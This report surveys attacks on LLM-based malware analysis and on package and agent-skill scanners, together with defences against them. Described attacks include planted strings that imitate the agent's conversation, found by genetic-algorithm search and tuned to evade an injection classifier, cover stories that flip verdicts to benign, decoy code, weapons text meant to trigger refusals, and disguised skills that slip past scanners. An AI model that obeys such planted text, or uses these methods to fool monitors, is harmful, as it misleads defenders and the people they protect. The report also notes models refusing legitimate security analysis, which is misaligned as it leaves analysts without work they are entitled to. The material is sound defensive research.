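| Imports | Which outside functions the program uses | Add harmless ones or hide some of those it needs |
| Decompiled code | How the program works | Disguise the code or add decoys, but the harmful part must still work |
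| Recorded behaviour | What the program did in an isolated environment | Make the program behave well when it detects a test |
| Digital signature | Who signed the file | Leave it out, but not sign as another company without that company's key |

The malware's author therefore controls nearly all the ordinary language that the model reads. Code and recorded behaviour are harder to falsify, because malware needs working instructions to do harm. But Santos-Grueiro points out in *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) that even a reliable record can contain the malware author's words. If a monitoring tool records that a program sent a message, the program did send it, but the text of the message may be false.

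Too much evidence can also prevent a model from reaching a verdict. In Choi's tests, all six models failed to give a verdict on 11 malicious files because the evidence collected from each file was too large, at 2.9 to 25.2 megabytes. The software limited the number of strings but not their length. A malware author could exploit such a gap.

### Misleading names and decoys

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an obfuscated script that simulates points pushing each other apart. The original version of the script called the repelling force "attraction". When asked to restore readable code, the model kept the wrong name in all 12 runs, including three where the prompt included a warning that the names might be hostile and an instruction to check them.

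In 15 of 17 runs, the model used a wrong name in the code but still identified the operation correctly in a comment or in its accompanying text. The wrong names would still mislead an analyst or a second program that relied on them. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead of a restoration, the wrong names survived in only one of five runs. The model seems to have treated restoration as a kind of translation that should preserve the original names.

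Opus 4.6 refused in all three runs to help with readable code that looked like working malware, but in a single exploratory test it analysed a disguised version in full. Guzmán Lorenzo worked alone, with two harmless scripts and almost entirely with one model, so these results may not hold for compiled malware. Still, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) raises the same concern about malware, that innocent-looking names could lead a model to a confident wrong answer, although models trained to reason were more robust.

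Decoy code can also mislead an agent. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, tested three agents on 24 puzzles from hacking competitions, most of which ask the solver to find a secret input that a program accepts. In one puzzle, the decompiler's output suggested that the program checked the input with a function that in fact never runs. Several agents analysed this function and produced a false solution. The agents tended to trust a tool's output or their own early theory, and to explain away evidence against it.

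Claude Code solved 15 puzzles with a decompiler and 17 without one. The difference is too small to show that decompilers hurt performance, but the 17 solutions do show that an agent can often work directly from lower-level instructions when it distrusts the decompiler's output. According to SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence*, an open-source tool that uses decoys to defeat AI-assisted reverse engineering slowed the analysis but didn't stop it, and the decoys can help defenders detect files that use the tool.

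### Strings that imitate the agent's own record

In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) attacked an agent that operates Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency. The agent combined Cline, a program that lets an LLM carry out coding tasks, with GhidraMCP, which connects the model to Ghidra.

At each step, such an agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the output of its tools. The researchers planted a string that imitates part of this conversation, in which the agent notices a fault in the decompilation, runs the decompiler again and receives different code. A model that accepts this false history describes the wrong program. In one test, the agent reported that a program prints the first ten Fibonacci numbers, when it only prints "Hello, World!"

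The researchers used a genetic algorithm to find effective wording for the sentences before and after the false code. The algorithm tries many pairs of sentences, keeps the best, recombines them and substitutes synonyms. It scores each pair by how likely the model is to produce the false report:

score(p, a) = Σ log P(tᵢ | c, p, a, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here p and a are the sentences before and after the false code, c is the rest of the conversation, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the false report. Calculating the score requires the model's probabilities, so the researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small model they could run themselves.

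The attack worked on all four programs in the study. It also worked when the agent used GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that the researchers had not used in the search. GPT-OSS-120B found text from the real program but did not change its conclusion, and in one case it explained the text as a leftover from older code. In a later set of 20 programs, the strings misled Qwen3-8B every time and GPT-OSS-120B 65% of the time.

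These programs were all short exercises, and neither model was among the strongest available. Ghidra also cuts off strings longer than 2,048 characters, which limits how complicated the false program can be. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that a human analyst would easily notice such a long and pointless string. The attack therefore threatens systems where nobody looks at the code, or where analysts must repeat the agent's work because they can no longer trust it.

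### Filters that failed against revised attacks

Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, tried to detect the planted strings before they reached the model. A simple filter searched for the angle brackets that some chat systems use to mark who is speaking. When the researchers replaced the angle brackets with square brackets, the filter caught none of the 20 programs. The change weakened the attack, but 8 programs still deceived Qwen3-8B and 10 deceived GPT-OSS-120B.

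The researchers then trained a classifier on text from 100 ordinary programs and 40 that contained injections. It had 100% recall and 83% precision on the test data. These percentages match a test with only five malicious texts and one false alarm, so they are weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on real software.

On the 20 attack programs, the classifier recognised every injection when it read a list of the program's strings. It recognised injections in only 15 of 24 functions when it read the decompiled code, which is what the agent receives. But a program's author can store a string so that it appears in the decompiled code and not in the string list, and a filter that reads only the list would miss it.

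The researchers next made the attack adaptive by changing the score to reward strings that deceived both the classifier and the model:

score = log(1 − P(malicious)) + λ log P(false report)

P(malicious) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text contains an attack, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to deceiving the model. With this score, the search found a successful attack for 13 of the 20 programs even though the classifier read the decompiled code. When the classifier read only the string list, and that list omitted the planted text, 18 of the 20 attacks succeeded.

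The paper is inconsistent about a third case, in which the classifier could see the text in the string list. Its methods section reports that no attack got past the classifier, but its results section reports that the attack succeeded on all 20 programs. Either way, the 13 out of 20 figure is more useful because it comes from a filter that read the same text as the agent.

The search used the classifier's probability estimates, which a company would normally keep secret. Without them, an attacker would have to submit many files and learn from the verdicts, or build a similar classifier to practise on. The result still shows that a filter can be much less effective against an attacker who revises their attacks than its score on a fixed set suggests.

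### A permission check outside the model

Santos-Grueiro tested RARE-Guard, a set of controls that work even if nobody recognises the hostile text. In each failure he studied, the tools extract the program's content correctly but the system then misuses it. The system may follow text from the program as an instruction, count one planted string as several independent findings, or later reuse an unproved note as fact. RARE-Bench is his set of test programs for these failures.

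Each program in RARE-Bench has a clean version and versions with misleading content, all of which produce the same results in a fixed set of checks. If the model reaches different conclusions about two versions of a program, the difference must therefore come from their content or from chance.

In the main test of whether models obey planted strings, Santos-Grueiro ran GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 programs, for a total of 40 cases. A planted string might be disguised as an analyst's note saying that the network checks can be skipped. Santos-Grueiro counted how often the models proposed the unsafe action that the string called for.

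| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Clean programs | Unsafe action proposed in 0 of 40 cases |
| Hostile programs, with their text mixed into the prompt | Unsafe action proposed in 35 of 40 cases |
| Hostile programs, with their text presented only as data | Unsafe action proposed in 15 of 40 cases |
| Permission check on those 15 proposals | 0 allowed |
| Permission check on legitimate requests from an analyst | 40 of 40 allowed |

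Presenting the text as data, as InjectDefuser does with page code, reduced the number of unsafe proposals by more than half.

For the permission check, the model has to submit each proposed action in a fixed format that gives the tool, its settings, the purpose and the supporting evidence. An ordinary program then checks that the tool is on an approved list, that the analyst has authorised the action, and that the settings and resource use are within limits. It rejects requests for unrestricted commands or for network addresses chosen by the attacker. The program's decision does not depend on how the model interprets text from the sample. That text may prompt the model to suggest a safe check, but it can't authorise anything.

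Allowing a legitimate action did not ensure a good analysis. Only 8 of the 40 cases with a legitimate request met the study's standard for completing the task. The check also does not prevent a false verdict, and neither do the minimal permissions of Microsoft's triage agent.

The 35 out of 40 is an unusually high success rate for planted text. In a broader study with 30 programs and four models, unprotected systems accepted the planted claim or instruction in 38 of 480 cases, or 8%. In a later test with real reverse-engineering tools, the hostile string reached the model in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The permission check therefore had nothing to block, and the evidence for it comes from the 15 proposals in the earlier test.

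### One string reported by three tools

Suppose a harmless program contains the string "credential_dump_enabled", which suggests that it steals passwords. Ghidra shows the string in the decompiled code, and r2pipe and angr report it in their own formats. A model that receives all three reports may treat them as independent evidence that the program steals passwords, although they all come from the same string.

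Counting the same evidence more than once can greatly inflate a probability estimate. Suppose one program in ten steals passwords, and a certain kind of text is five times as common in those programs as in others. One report of the text raises the probability that a program steals passwords from 10% to 36%. Three independent reports of the same strength would raise it to 93%, but if all three come from one string, the probability should stay at 36%.

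RARE-Guard keeps a table, outside the model, of where each piece of evidence came from. The model can cite evidence only by its identifier and cannot edit the table. When the model makes a claim, the software does the following:

1. It looks up the cited evidence and rejects the claim if an identifier is unknown.
2. It checks that the evidence is of the right kind. A string proves only that the text is present, while a claim about what a program can do may require code that the program could actually reach.
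3. It counts the suitable pieces of evidence and compares the total with the threshold for that claim.
4. It groups pieces that come from the same place in the program, or that derive from the same recorded source, and counts each group once.
5. It applies the same threshold again. If the claim now falls short, the software marks it as insufficiently supported.

Santos-Grueiro compared this procedure with a version that stopped after the third step. Both versions evaluated the same draft reports, so any difference had to come from the grouping. In the test with real tools, using two models on 16 new programs produced 32 combined reports of each kind.

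| Claim in the combined report | Validated without grouping | Validated with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| False, with all evidence from one place in the program | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| False, with evidence from different places but one source | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| True and properly supported | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| False, in clean programs | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |

Grouping by place alone did not help with the 16 reports in the second row. The software also needed a record of how the pieces of evidence derived from one another. Grouping can't correct a false claim that has another cause, as the last row shows.

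An earlier test on the 20 programs gave a similar but less extreme result. The software validated 23 of 40 false claims without grouping and none with it, and grouping kept all 40 true claims. The benefit disappeared when Santos-Grueiro replaced the real table of origins with one that gave every piece of evidence a separate origin.

In a smaller test, using only one tool also prevented the false claims, but it could lose real findings. The software validated all 16 true claims when the model received only Ghidra's output, compared with 9 for r2pipe alone and 5 for angr alone. Ghidra alone did as well as the combined report with grouping. However, these were small programs that Ghidra could analyze easily, and relying on one tool is risky when it gets something wrong.

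SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* gives examples of such misreadings. The company built a system in which four AI agents examine Mac malware, each with a different tool. Every agent must confirm or reject the previous agents' claims. In one sample, the tool radare2 changed a character in the address of the attacker's server, and Ghidra supplied the correct address. In another, the agents rejected a "download" command that existed only in the output of one decompiler. SentinelOne gives no overall error rate.

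Agreement between tools is good evidence against this kind of mistake, because different tools seldom make the same one. But every tool reads a planted string correctly, so agreement does little to rule out that kind of deception. The agents also see one another's findings and all run on Claude models, so they may share a misunderstanding. SentinelOne does require the final report to give a location in the program for every claimed capability, and a system could use those locations to detect when several findings rest on the same string. Microsoft's Project Ire also combines several decompilers and analysis tools, so the problem extends beyond laboratory experiments.

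RARE-Guard depends on a complete table of origins. If one program summarises the evidence in ordinary prose for another, the links between the evidence and its origins are lost, and later software can't reliably restore them. A malware author could also plant several unrelated pieces of evidence, which would have different origins in the table even though one person wrote them all. Santos-Grueiro warns that separate origins do not prove independence. The requirement for the right kind of evidence makes this attack harder, because the malware author would have to write suitable code as well as text.

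A falsehood can reach the analyst through free text as well as through the structured claim. In all 32 reports with a false claim, the model repeated the claim in a free-text field that the software did not check. Santos-Grueiro then added a program that writes the final report only from checked claims, and the resulting reports always matched the software's decisions.

### Unproved notes and the limits of the tests

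During a long investigation, agents may store notes and retrieve them days later. If one agent writes that a program "may belong" to a known malware family, a later agent could repeat this as an established fact. RARE-Guard therefore stores each note with its status, its evidence and a mark showing that it came from untrusted content. A retrieved note keeps its status unless new evidence that passes the usual checks changes it.

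In the test, the models submitted 8 of 16 notes for storage as proved, and the evidence check downgraded all eight to hypotheses. When the models later retrieved the notes without new evidence, they never requested proved status for any of them, whether or not the software had kept the note's status. The storage control preserved the notes correctly, but the test could not show whether the control would have stopped a model from misusing one.

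The RARE-Bench programs are all small, harmless and written for the benchmark, and they run on one kind of Linux system. The tests of the separate controls used only two models and narrowly defined tasks, and none involved an agent that could plan a long investigation and choose its tools freely. Santos-Grueiro designed both the attacks and the controls, but he fixed the programs and rules for these tests before collecting the answers.

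The false claims also mostly made harmless programs look dangerous. An attacker might want this to waste an analyst's time or blame another group, but most malware authors want their programs to look harmless. The same rules could apply to evidence that a program is harmless, and another experiment shows why that evidence needs checking.

### A believable innocent story

*ALIBI*, by researchers at the South Korean company 78ResearchLab, tests a cover story on real malware. Without changing each file's code or imports, the researchers added a block of text that presents the malware as part of a real security product. Security products may legitimately monitor other programs, record the screen or start with the computer, so the story can explain much of what the model sees. The file's date and version also match the claimed product.

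The test used 50 Windows samples and 40 Linux samples, and each model analysed each file once. The models received strings, imports and other details, but no decompiled code or recorded behaviour. The Windows results cover only the 35 files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified as malicious before the researchers added the story.

| Model | Windows files called benign | Windows files not called malicious | Linux files called benign | Linux files not called malicious |
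|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The columns for files not called malicious include benign verdicts, but the verdicts from GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in those columns were weaker than "malicious" without being benign, mainly "suspicious". A "suspicious" verdict can still help an attacker if analysts deal with malicious files first. But the figures for these two models probably overstate the story's effect, because the researchers chose the Windows files based on Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro called nine files suspicious both with and without the story, and some of those may be among the 25 counted for it.

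The security-product story, with matching file details, changed Gemini's verdict to benign for 30 of the 35 Windows files, while a direct order to call the file benign changed none. The story worked almost as well without the file details, changing 29 verdicts. A claim of authorised security testing changed 18, and a claim that the file was an academic sample changed 14.

The story worked best when it explained the file's actual features. Many of the Linux samples resembled software for taking over routers and other small devices, which there is less reason to include in a security product. In pilot tests, contradictory details led the model to call the file an impostor. An attacker therefore has to fit the story to the malware, which takes more work than copying one command into every file.

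The researchers then changed the prompt to tell Gemini that a program's author controls its strings and file details, and that any claims the file contains about the program need verification. Benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. All the files were malware, so the test can't show whether the same prompt would make Gemini suspect genuine security products, which normally contain text describing what they do.

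The researchers also propose checking the story before the model judges it. Software could verify the digital signature instead of accepting text that says the file is signed. It could also compare the file's name, size and version with those of the real product, and tell the model whether each claim is verified, unverified or contradicted. The researchers did not test these checks. The checks should work well against malware that claims to be a well-known company's signed product, because the malware's author can't easily produce that company's signature. They would help less with a story about an obscure company or an unsigned tool, since many harmless programs have no signature.

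### The cost of replacing the model's verdict with rules

A system could go further and let fixed rules decide the verdict from the model's findings. Choi, who also worked on *ALIBI*, tested this on 1,195 Windows and Linux files with six models. In one version, the model gave a verdict directly. In the other, it listed its findings, and a program calculated a score from them:

score = Σ (weight of the finding's category × multiplier for its severity)

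A suspicious function raises the score, for example, and a trusted signature lowers it. The program then compares the total with fixed thresholds.

Direct verdicts were more accurate than the rules for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rules reduced the share of harmless Windows files flagged from 18.5% to 12.8%, but they also reduced recall on Windows malware from 99.3% to 57.7%. Removing some of the suspicious details from the evidence also lowered recall more under the rules than under direct verdicts. An organisation that adopted such rules to resist planted text could therefore miss much more ordinary malware.

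The high accuracy of the direct verdicts also calls for caution. In Choi's collection, a classifier given only the type of processor each file was written for reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on malicious and harmless files) of 87% on Windows and 84% on Linux. Real incoming files would probably be harder to tell apart.

The rules performed poorly partly because of how Choi designed them. The score adds up all the findings without grouping those that share an origin, and Choi chose the weights in advance instead of learning them from data. Santos-Grueiro's controls check only whether one claim has enough separate support. A system could apply them to claims that would close a case, such as the claim that a file belongs to a security product, and leave the rest of the evidence to the model.

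## Scanning software packages and agent skills before installation

A malware analyst may spend hours on one suspicious program, but public software registries receive new code all day, and nobody can study every release that closely. PyPI, the Python Package Index, distributes reusable code called packages to Python programmers, and npm does the same for JavaScript. Anyone with an account can publish a release, and other people can install it immediately. Installing a package usually also installs the packages it depends on, so programmers run a lot of code that neither they nor their colleagues have read.

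Attackers can publish faster than people can review. *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, by the network security vendor Zscaler, cites a count of about 314 malicious releases within six seconds in May 2026. On 8 June, attackers published malicious versions of six packages for biologists in under a minute. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) reports that PyPI quarantined them 3 to 23 minutes later. Stolen data began to reach the attackers' account after about 20 minutes, so the quarantine was slightly too slow.

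Automatic scanners do most of the triage. Ordinary programs unpack a release, compare it with known malware and look for suspicious features, such as code that runs during installation. Some pipelines then give the files to an LLM, which explains the code or returns a verdict. A verdict of malicious can lead to a report to the registry or stop a customer's computer from installing the package. Probably nobody looks again at a release judged benign.

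### The Hades packages

The June attacks were part of a campaign named Hades after a phrase the attackers attached to the online folders holding their stolen data. The Hacker News (2026) reported a first wave of 37 malicious files across 19 PyPI packages. *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, by Socket, a company that sells package scanning, reported 23 more package versions. Some were infected releases of genuine packages, and others imitated the names of popular packages.

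In the first wave, a small file made Python run the attackers' code every time Python started. This code downloaded Bun, a legitimate program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run a heavily disguised script. The script collected passwords, cloud credentials and the tokens that developers use to publish packages. It could then use a victim's tokens to publish infected versions of the victim's packages.

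### One header or two

The script opens with a long comment written for AI scanners, and published descriptions of that comment differ. Raj writes that the first 99 lines contain a fake command to switch off a model's safety rules, then a request for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. Socket also describes fake system instructions, and content that could make a model refuse before it reaches the malware. StepSecurity, which sells protection for the systems that build software, instead describes an order to ignore the disguised code, classify the package as verified clean infrastructure and write a favourable report.

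There was probably only one header, built around the request for weapons. Raj and StepSecurity both examined version 0.8.101 of a package called ensmallen, and StepSecurity says the related packages carried the same malicious code. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database, reports weapons text in one of them. Raj quotes only part of the header, so the rest could contain an order to report the package as clean. StepSecurity may also have misunderstood what the text was for.

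Some doubt remains, because Raj and StepSecurity disagree about other parts of the same release. Raj says a compiled component started the malware and the ordinary Python code was unchanged, while StepSecurity found the code that starts it in an ordinary Python file. They also report different versions of Bun. Zscaler lists hashes for two variants of the script, so Raj and StepSecurity may have examined different files.

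Teaching a model to ignore orders in a file helps when the file tells it to report the package as clean. But a file that contains a request for weapons can still defeat the scan even if the model disobeys, because the attacker wants the model to refuse.

### Whether provoked refusals work

Raj, Socket and StepSecurity do not report testing the header on a model. OSV's entry says the text causes scanners to skip the file, but describes no test. *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), published by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, relays a claim that Anthropic's Claude stopped its analysis when researchers tried the header. Socket's account of the later packages mentions no such test, and one halted session would show only that a refusal is possible. Socket published its own AI scanner's correct analysis of a malicious package from the campaign, but that package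 lacked the script that contained the header, so the analysis does not show whether the scanner could resist it.

Experiments with similar text give mixed results. When Guzmán Lorenzo put weapons requests into a readable, harmless script, Claude Opus 4.6 analysed it normally, though this was a single run. The model also dismissed other planted text, such as legal threats and false comments, as dead code or prompt injection.

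The models were much more likely to refuse when the code looked like working malware. Opus 4.6 refused three times, as described earlier, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in all three of its runs. Refusals also depended on how the task was worded. Opus refused five times out of five when the prompt presented a disguised but harmless script in security terms, and once in five when the prompt had a practical purpose.

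Some of these refusals may have been useful to a defender. A model that declines to help because the code is malware has given a scanner the right answer, provided the next program can recognise it. Guzmán Lorenzo's software detected refusals by searching each reply for phrases such as "I won't", "malware" and "do not run", and a manual check of ten replies agreed with its results.

Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke refusals more systematically in *Acoda*. They wanted to protect programmers' code from AI analysis, though a malware author could use the same approach. They devised eight kinds of alteration that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, including alarming comments and names that suggest violence. For each of 100 Python programs, they used a genetic algorithm to choose a combination of three alterations, then asked models to restore the original code.

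| Model | Refusals with random alterations | Refusals with chosen alterations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 26% | 70% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21% | 84% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0% | 0% |

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, but larger ones also refused. GPT-4o refused in more than 40% of cases, even though the algorithm had not used GPT-4o to choose the alterations. Rao and colleagues suspect that CodeGemma never refused because it had little safety training. If they are right, the attack exploits safety training and could work better on models that refuse dangerous requests more often.

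The refusal rates may be too high, because the researchers also counted replies that only reported difficulty restoring the code. Restoring code is also a different task from judging it. In Koide and colleagues' test on phishing pages, which was closer to scanning, provocative text stopped GPT-5 less often than the code alterations stopped GPT-4o.

The Hades header could therefore have stopped some scanners, depending on the model and the prompt, but security companies still found the packages within minutes. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Socket's assessment that the header is a practical trick against systems that rely on an LLM first, but "not a magical bypass" of other detection. Fixed rules, checks for disguised code and records of behaviour still work if a model stops its analysis. In a related attack on another project, a code-formatting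 program blocked the malicious file twice because the file broke the project's formatting rules, according to StepSecurity's co-founder, quoted in The Hacker News.

### Refusals in ordinary security work

A model may also refuse to scan a package that contains no text written for an AI. Guzmán Lorenzo's small tests suggest that a refusal can be triggered by code that steals passwords or by the scanner's own instructions, which naturally mention malware and attacks. Some harmless packages could have the same effect, such as a library for studying dangerous viruses or a collection of attacks for testing a company's defences.

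If Opus 4.6 also analyses disguised malware-like code outside that single test, refusals will be most common for malware that a scanner could easily recognise. A malware author who leaves some harmful code readable might stop a model from examining the rest of the file. In another exploratory test, on a partly disguised file with realistic malware, the model called the whole file malicious and would not read further. That verdict would have been enough to block the file, but victims would still not have known what the malware had taken.

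A security company can try to get a model with looser restrictions or run an open model on its own computers. This should reduce refusals, but a model that never refuses may still be bad at the job. CodeGemma refused nothing in Rao and colleagues' test, yet its restored programs failed 50% of the test cases. Looser restrictions also don't protect against an instruction in a file telling the model to return a clean verdict. The company therefore still needs a rule for files on which the model gives no answer.

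### What to do without a verdict

Zscaler recommends that a scanner escalate any file it refuses to analyse, and never clear it. A pipeline can break this rule by accident. For example, if a program blocks a package only when the model's answer contains "malicious: true", it will let through any package the model refuses to analyse, because a refusal doesn't contain that entry.

The default makes a large difference. Suppose a scanner reads 10,000 releases a day, 20 of them malicious, and normally catches 18 of those. The attackers then add text that makes the model refuse 8 of the 20, and the scanner still catches about 11 of the other 12. Suppose refusals, oversized files and technical faults also leave 50 harmless releases without a verdict.

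| Situation | Malicious releases blocked or held | Harmless releases held without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal text, missing verdicts count as a pass | 18 of 20 | 0 |
| Refusal text, missing verdicts count as a pass | 11 of 20 | 0 |
| Refusal text, missing verdicts lead to a hold | 19 of 20 | 50 |

If releases are held for review, an attacker would do better to omit the refusal text, because it makes a malicious release slightly more likely to be stopped. Of the 58 releases awaiting review, 8 are malicious, compared with 1 in 500 of all releases.

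The 58 releases do not all need a human reviewer. The scanner could remove the comments and ask the model again. It should record the removed text as evidence, because an honest developer would have little reason to include a request for a nuclear weapon in a package. If the model still refuses, the scanner could use another model or run the package in isolation. A person would then review only the unresolved releases, which would make it harder for attackers to overwhelm staff with refusals.

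If the model reads only part of a file, the scanner should also treat the verdict as missing. The Hades script is 5.4 megabytes, probably more than a million tokens, and its first 99 lines contain only the decoy. A scanner that sends a model just the beginning of each file would get a verdict on the decoy, not the malware. It needs to record how much of the file the model read and treat the rest as unexamined.

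Registries publish releases before anyone has judged them, and quarantining a release takes time, so Zscaler advises companies to wait before they install anything new. A one-day delay would have protected a company from the six packages that Raj describes, because PyPI had quarantined all of them within half an hour. However, urgent security fixes also arrive a day late unless someone makes an exception.

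### Genuine signatures on malicious packages

A scanner can also compare a package with outside evidence, as a phishing detector compares a page with the brand's real domains. Many packages now come with provenance, a signed record of the system that built them and the source code it used. Attackers have found ways to obtain genuine records for malicious packages. In May 2026, attackers ran code inside the build system of TanStack, an open-source project. According to Zscaler, they published 84 malicious files across 42 packages in six minutes, all with valid signatures.

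The signatures correctly showed that TanStack's system had built the files, but not that the person controlling the system was honest. Raj and StepSecurity both found that the Hades malware can obtain such signatures from a victim's build system. Unlike most phishers, an attacker who takes over a package's build system inherits its genuine identity. Zscaler advises companies to combine signatures with checks for unusual behaviour, such as a burst of releases or publication at an odd hour.

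### Agent skills

The Hades malware also plants instructions for AI coding assistants. StepSecurity found that Hades searches a developer's folders for the settings files of 14 AI tools and changes them so that the assistant starts the malware. Agent skills are a normal way to distribute instructions for AI assistants. A skill is a folder of plain-language directions, often with scripts, that teaches an AI agent to do a task. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills within months of the format's release in late 2025. Most came from the community and were not reviewed.

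A malicious skill can access whatever the agent can, which may include a developer's files, passwords and command line. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers uploaded more than 300 skills to one marketplace. The skills contained instructions for the agent to install supposedly necessary software, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

Skills are harder to judge than emails or programs because every skill contains instructions for an AI. A filter can treat a command to an AI as suspicious in an invoice, but not in a skill. The scanner's model has to read the instructions without following them and decide whether an agent that did follow them would cause harm. The harm may also depend on both the instructions and a script included in the skill. The instructions may only tell the agent to run the script, which does nothing until then.

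### How disguised skills got past scanners

Ji and colleagues tested eight skill scanners. Six applied fixed rules to the files, and two also used an LLM. All eight assessed how a skill looked before anyone ran it, and each skipped some folders or file types to save time and avoid false alarms. An agent that later runs the skill can still use the skipped files.

Ji and colleagues collected 1,613 skills that published threat reports had linked to attackers. They disguised each skill in two ways without removing its harmful behaviour. One method rewrote or moved the parts that a scanner recognised. The other, called packing, hid the original skill where the scanner did not check and left a harmless-looking cover in its place. The cover restored the original when an agent ran it. The researchers measured the bypass rate, the share of skills that a scanner flagged before the disguise and cleared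 afterwards.

Packing got at least 96% of the flagged skills past each rule-based scanner and more than 90% past both scanners that use an LLM. Rewriting got more than 80% past five of the rule-based scanners, 68% past the sixth, and 96% past Cisco's scanner, one of the two that use an LLM. The rewriting attack was adaptive, unlike the fixed messages in the InjectDefuser test. The program scanned each rewritten skill again, kept the changes that removed a warning, and continued until no warnings were left or it reached a limit. A real attacker could do the same, because the scanners are open source and anyone can run them privately.

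The results for the two scanners that use an LLM are less certain, because Ji and colleagues tested them on a random sample of only 100 skills to limit the cost. Before packing, Cisco's scanner raised only 26 serious warnings on its sample, so its bypass rate is based on at most 26 skills. The method also worked more by moving the harmful text to a place the model would not read than by deceiving the model. When a model flagged a cover that looked empty, another LLM rewrote the cover until it passed.

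Disguising a skill did not seem to make it less effective. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues gave Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 up to 87 tasks, using ordinary skills in their original and disguised forms. Success rates were 1 to 10 percentage points higher with the disguised skills, and they found no statistically detectable loss.

### Running the skill and following the data

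An attacker can disguise a skill that steals secrets, but the skill still has to read a secret and send it somewhere. Ji and colleagues therefore built SkillDetonate, a dynamic analysis tool that runs the skill with a real agent in an isolated environment. It bases its verdict on a record of what happened during the run, not on the agent's opinion of the skill.

Suppose a skill claims to produce status reports but steals a cloud password. SkillDetonate would detect the theft as follows:

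1. The agent tries to read the file that holds the password. SkillDetonate intercepts the request and returns a unique marker, such as "#data7", so the agent never receives a real secret.
2. The agent writes the marker into a report. It could have learned the marker only from the password file, so SkillDetonate knows that the report contains sensitive data.
3. A script reads the report and saves an encrypted copy. The marker is no longer visible, but SkillDetonate treats everything a program writes after reading sensitive data as sensitive too.
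4. Another program reads the copy and sends it to a server. If the server is not on a list of approved addresses, SkillDetonate calls the skill malicious.

Under a separate rule against damage and unwanted software, the skill may write only to approved folders, and SkillDetonate reports any program the skill installs or runs from an untrusted source. To deal with packed skills, SkillDetonate also watches for new instruction files and gives any that the skill creates to the agent to carry out.

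Ji and colleagues compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with a simple reviewer, the same agent and model asked whether the skill was malicious. One set of tests used the original and disguised forms of 150 malicious skills from a benchmark called SkillJect. The other used 622 malicious skills that real attackers had published.

| Skills tested | Cisco's scanner | Simple reviewer | SkillDetonate |
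|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, original | 64% | 55% | 98% |
| Benchmark, rewritten | 5% | 52% | 97% |
| Benchmark, packed | 24% | 79% | 95% |
| Real, original | 99% | 84% | 88% |
| Real, rewritten | 10% | 79% | 84% |
| Real, packed | 10% | 57% | 91% |
| Harmless skills wrongly flagged (average) | 11% | 14% | 2% |

SkillDetonate caught an average of 97% of the benchmark skills and 87% of the real ones. It also caught 89% of the benchmark skills that Ji and colleagues had disguised with another team's method. Including these lowers the benchmark average to 95%. The result is useful evidence because Ji and colleagues had not designed the disguise themselves.

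The simple reviewer was far more robust to rewriting than Cisco's scanner. An LLM that evaluates what a skill does may be less sensitive to changes in wording. But the comparison is unfair because the researchers had revised the disguises against Cisco's scanner and not against the reviewer. After packing, Cisco's scanner flagged 30% of harmless skills and the reviewer flagged 38%, because unpacking looks suspicious. SkillDetonate flagged none of them, since unpacking a harmless skill does not leak anything.

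In tests with data tracking switched off, SkillDetonate caught nearly as many malicious skills, but its false positive rate rose from 2% to 16% because many legitimate skills read a sensitive file or use the network. Without the step that carries out newly created instructions, it caught only 30% of the packed skills.

### Costs and missed skills

Running a skill took about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Running every skill in a marketplace of 40,000 would take about 1,700 hours of computing, or 17 hours on 100 machines. The marketplace could do this once, but it would have to test a skill again whenever the author changed it.

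Lightweight scanners can save some of this work by rejecting obvious malware, and Cisco's scanner caught more of the undisguised real malicious skills than SkillDetonate did. But they can't safely clear a skill, because disguised malware would also pass. Most skills are presumably harmless and wouldn't be rejected, so the marketplace would still have to run nearly all of them.

SkillDetonate's false positives could also outnumber its correct detections. If 400 of the 40,000 skills were malicious, it would catch about 348 at its 87% detection rate and miss 52. At a 2% false-positive rate, it would flag 792 harmless skills as well, so fewer than a third of the flagged skills would be malicious. The 2% rate is uncertain because it comes from 3 errors in 150 tests, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or almost 6%.

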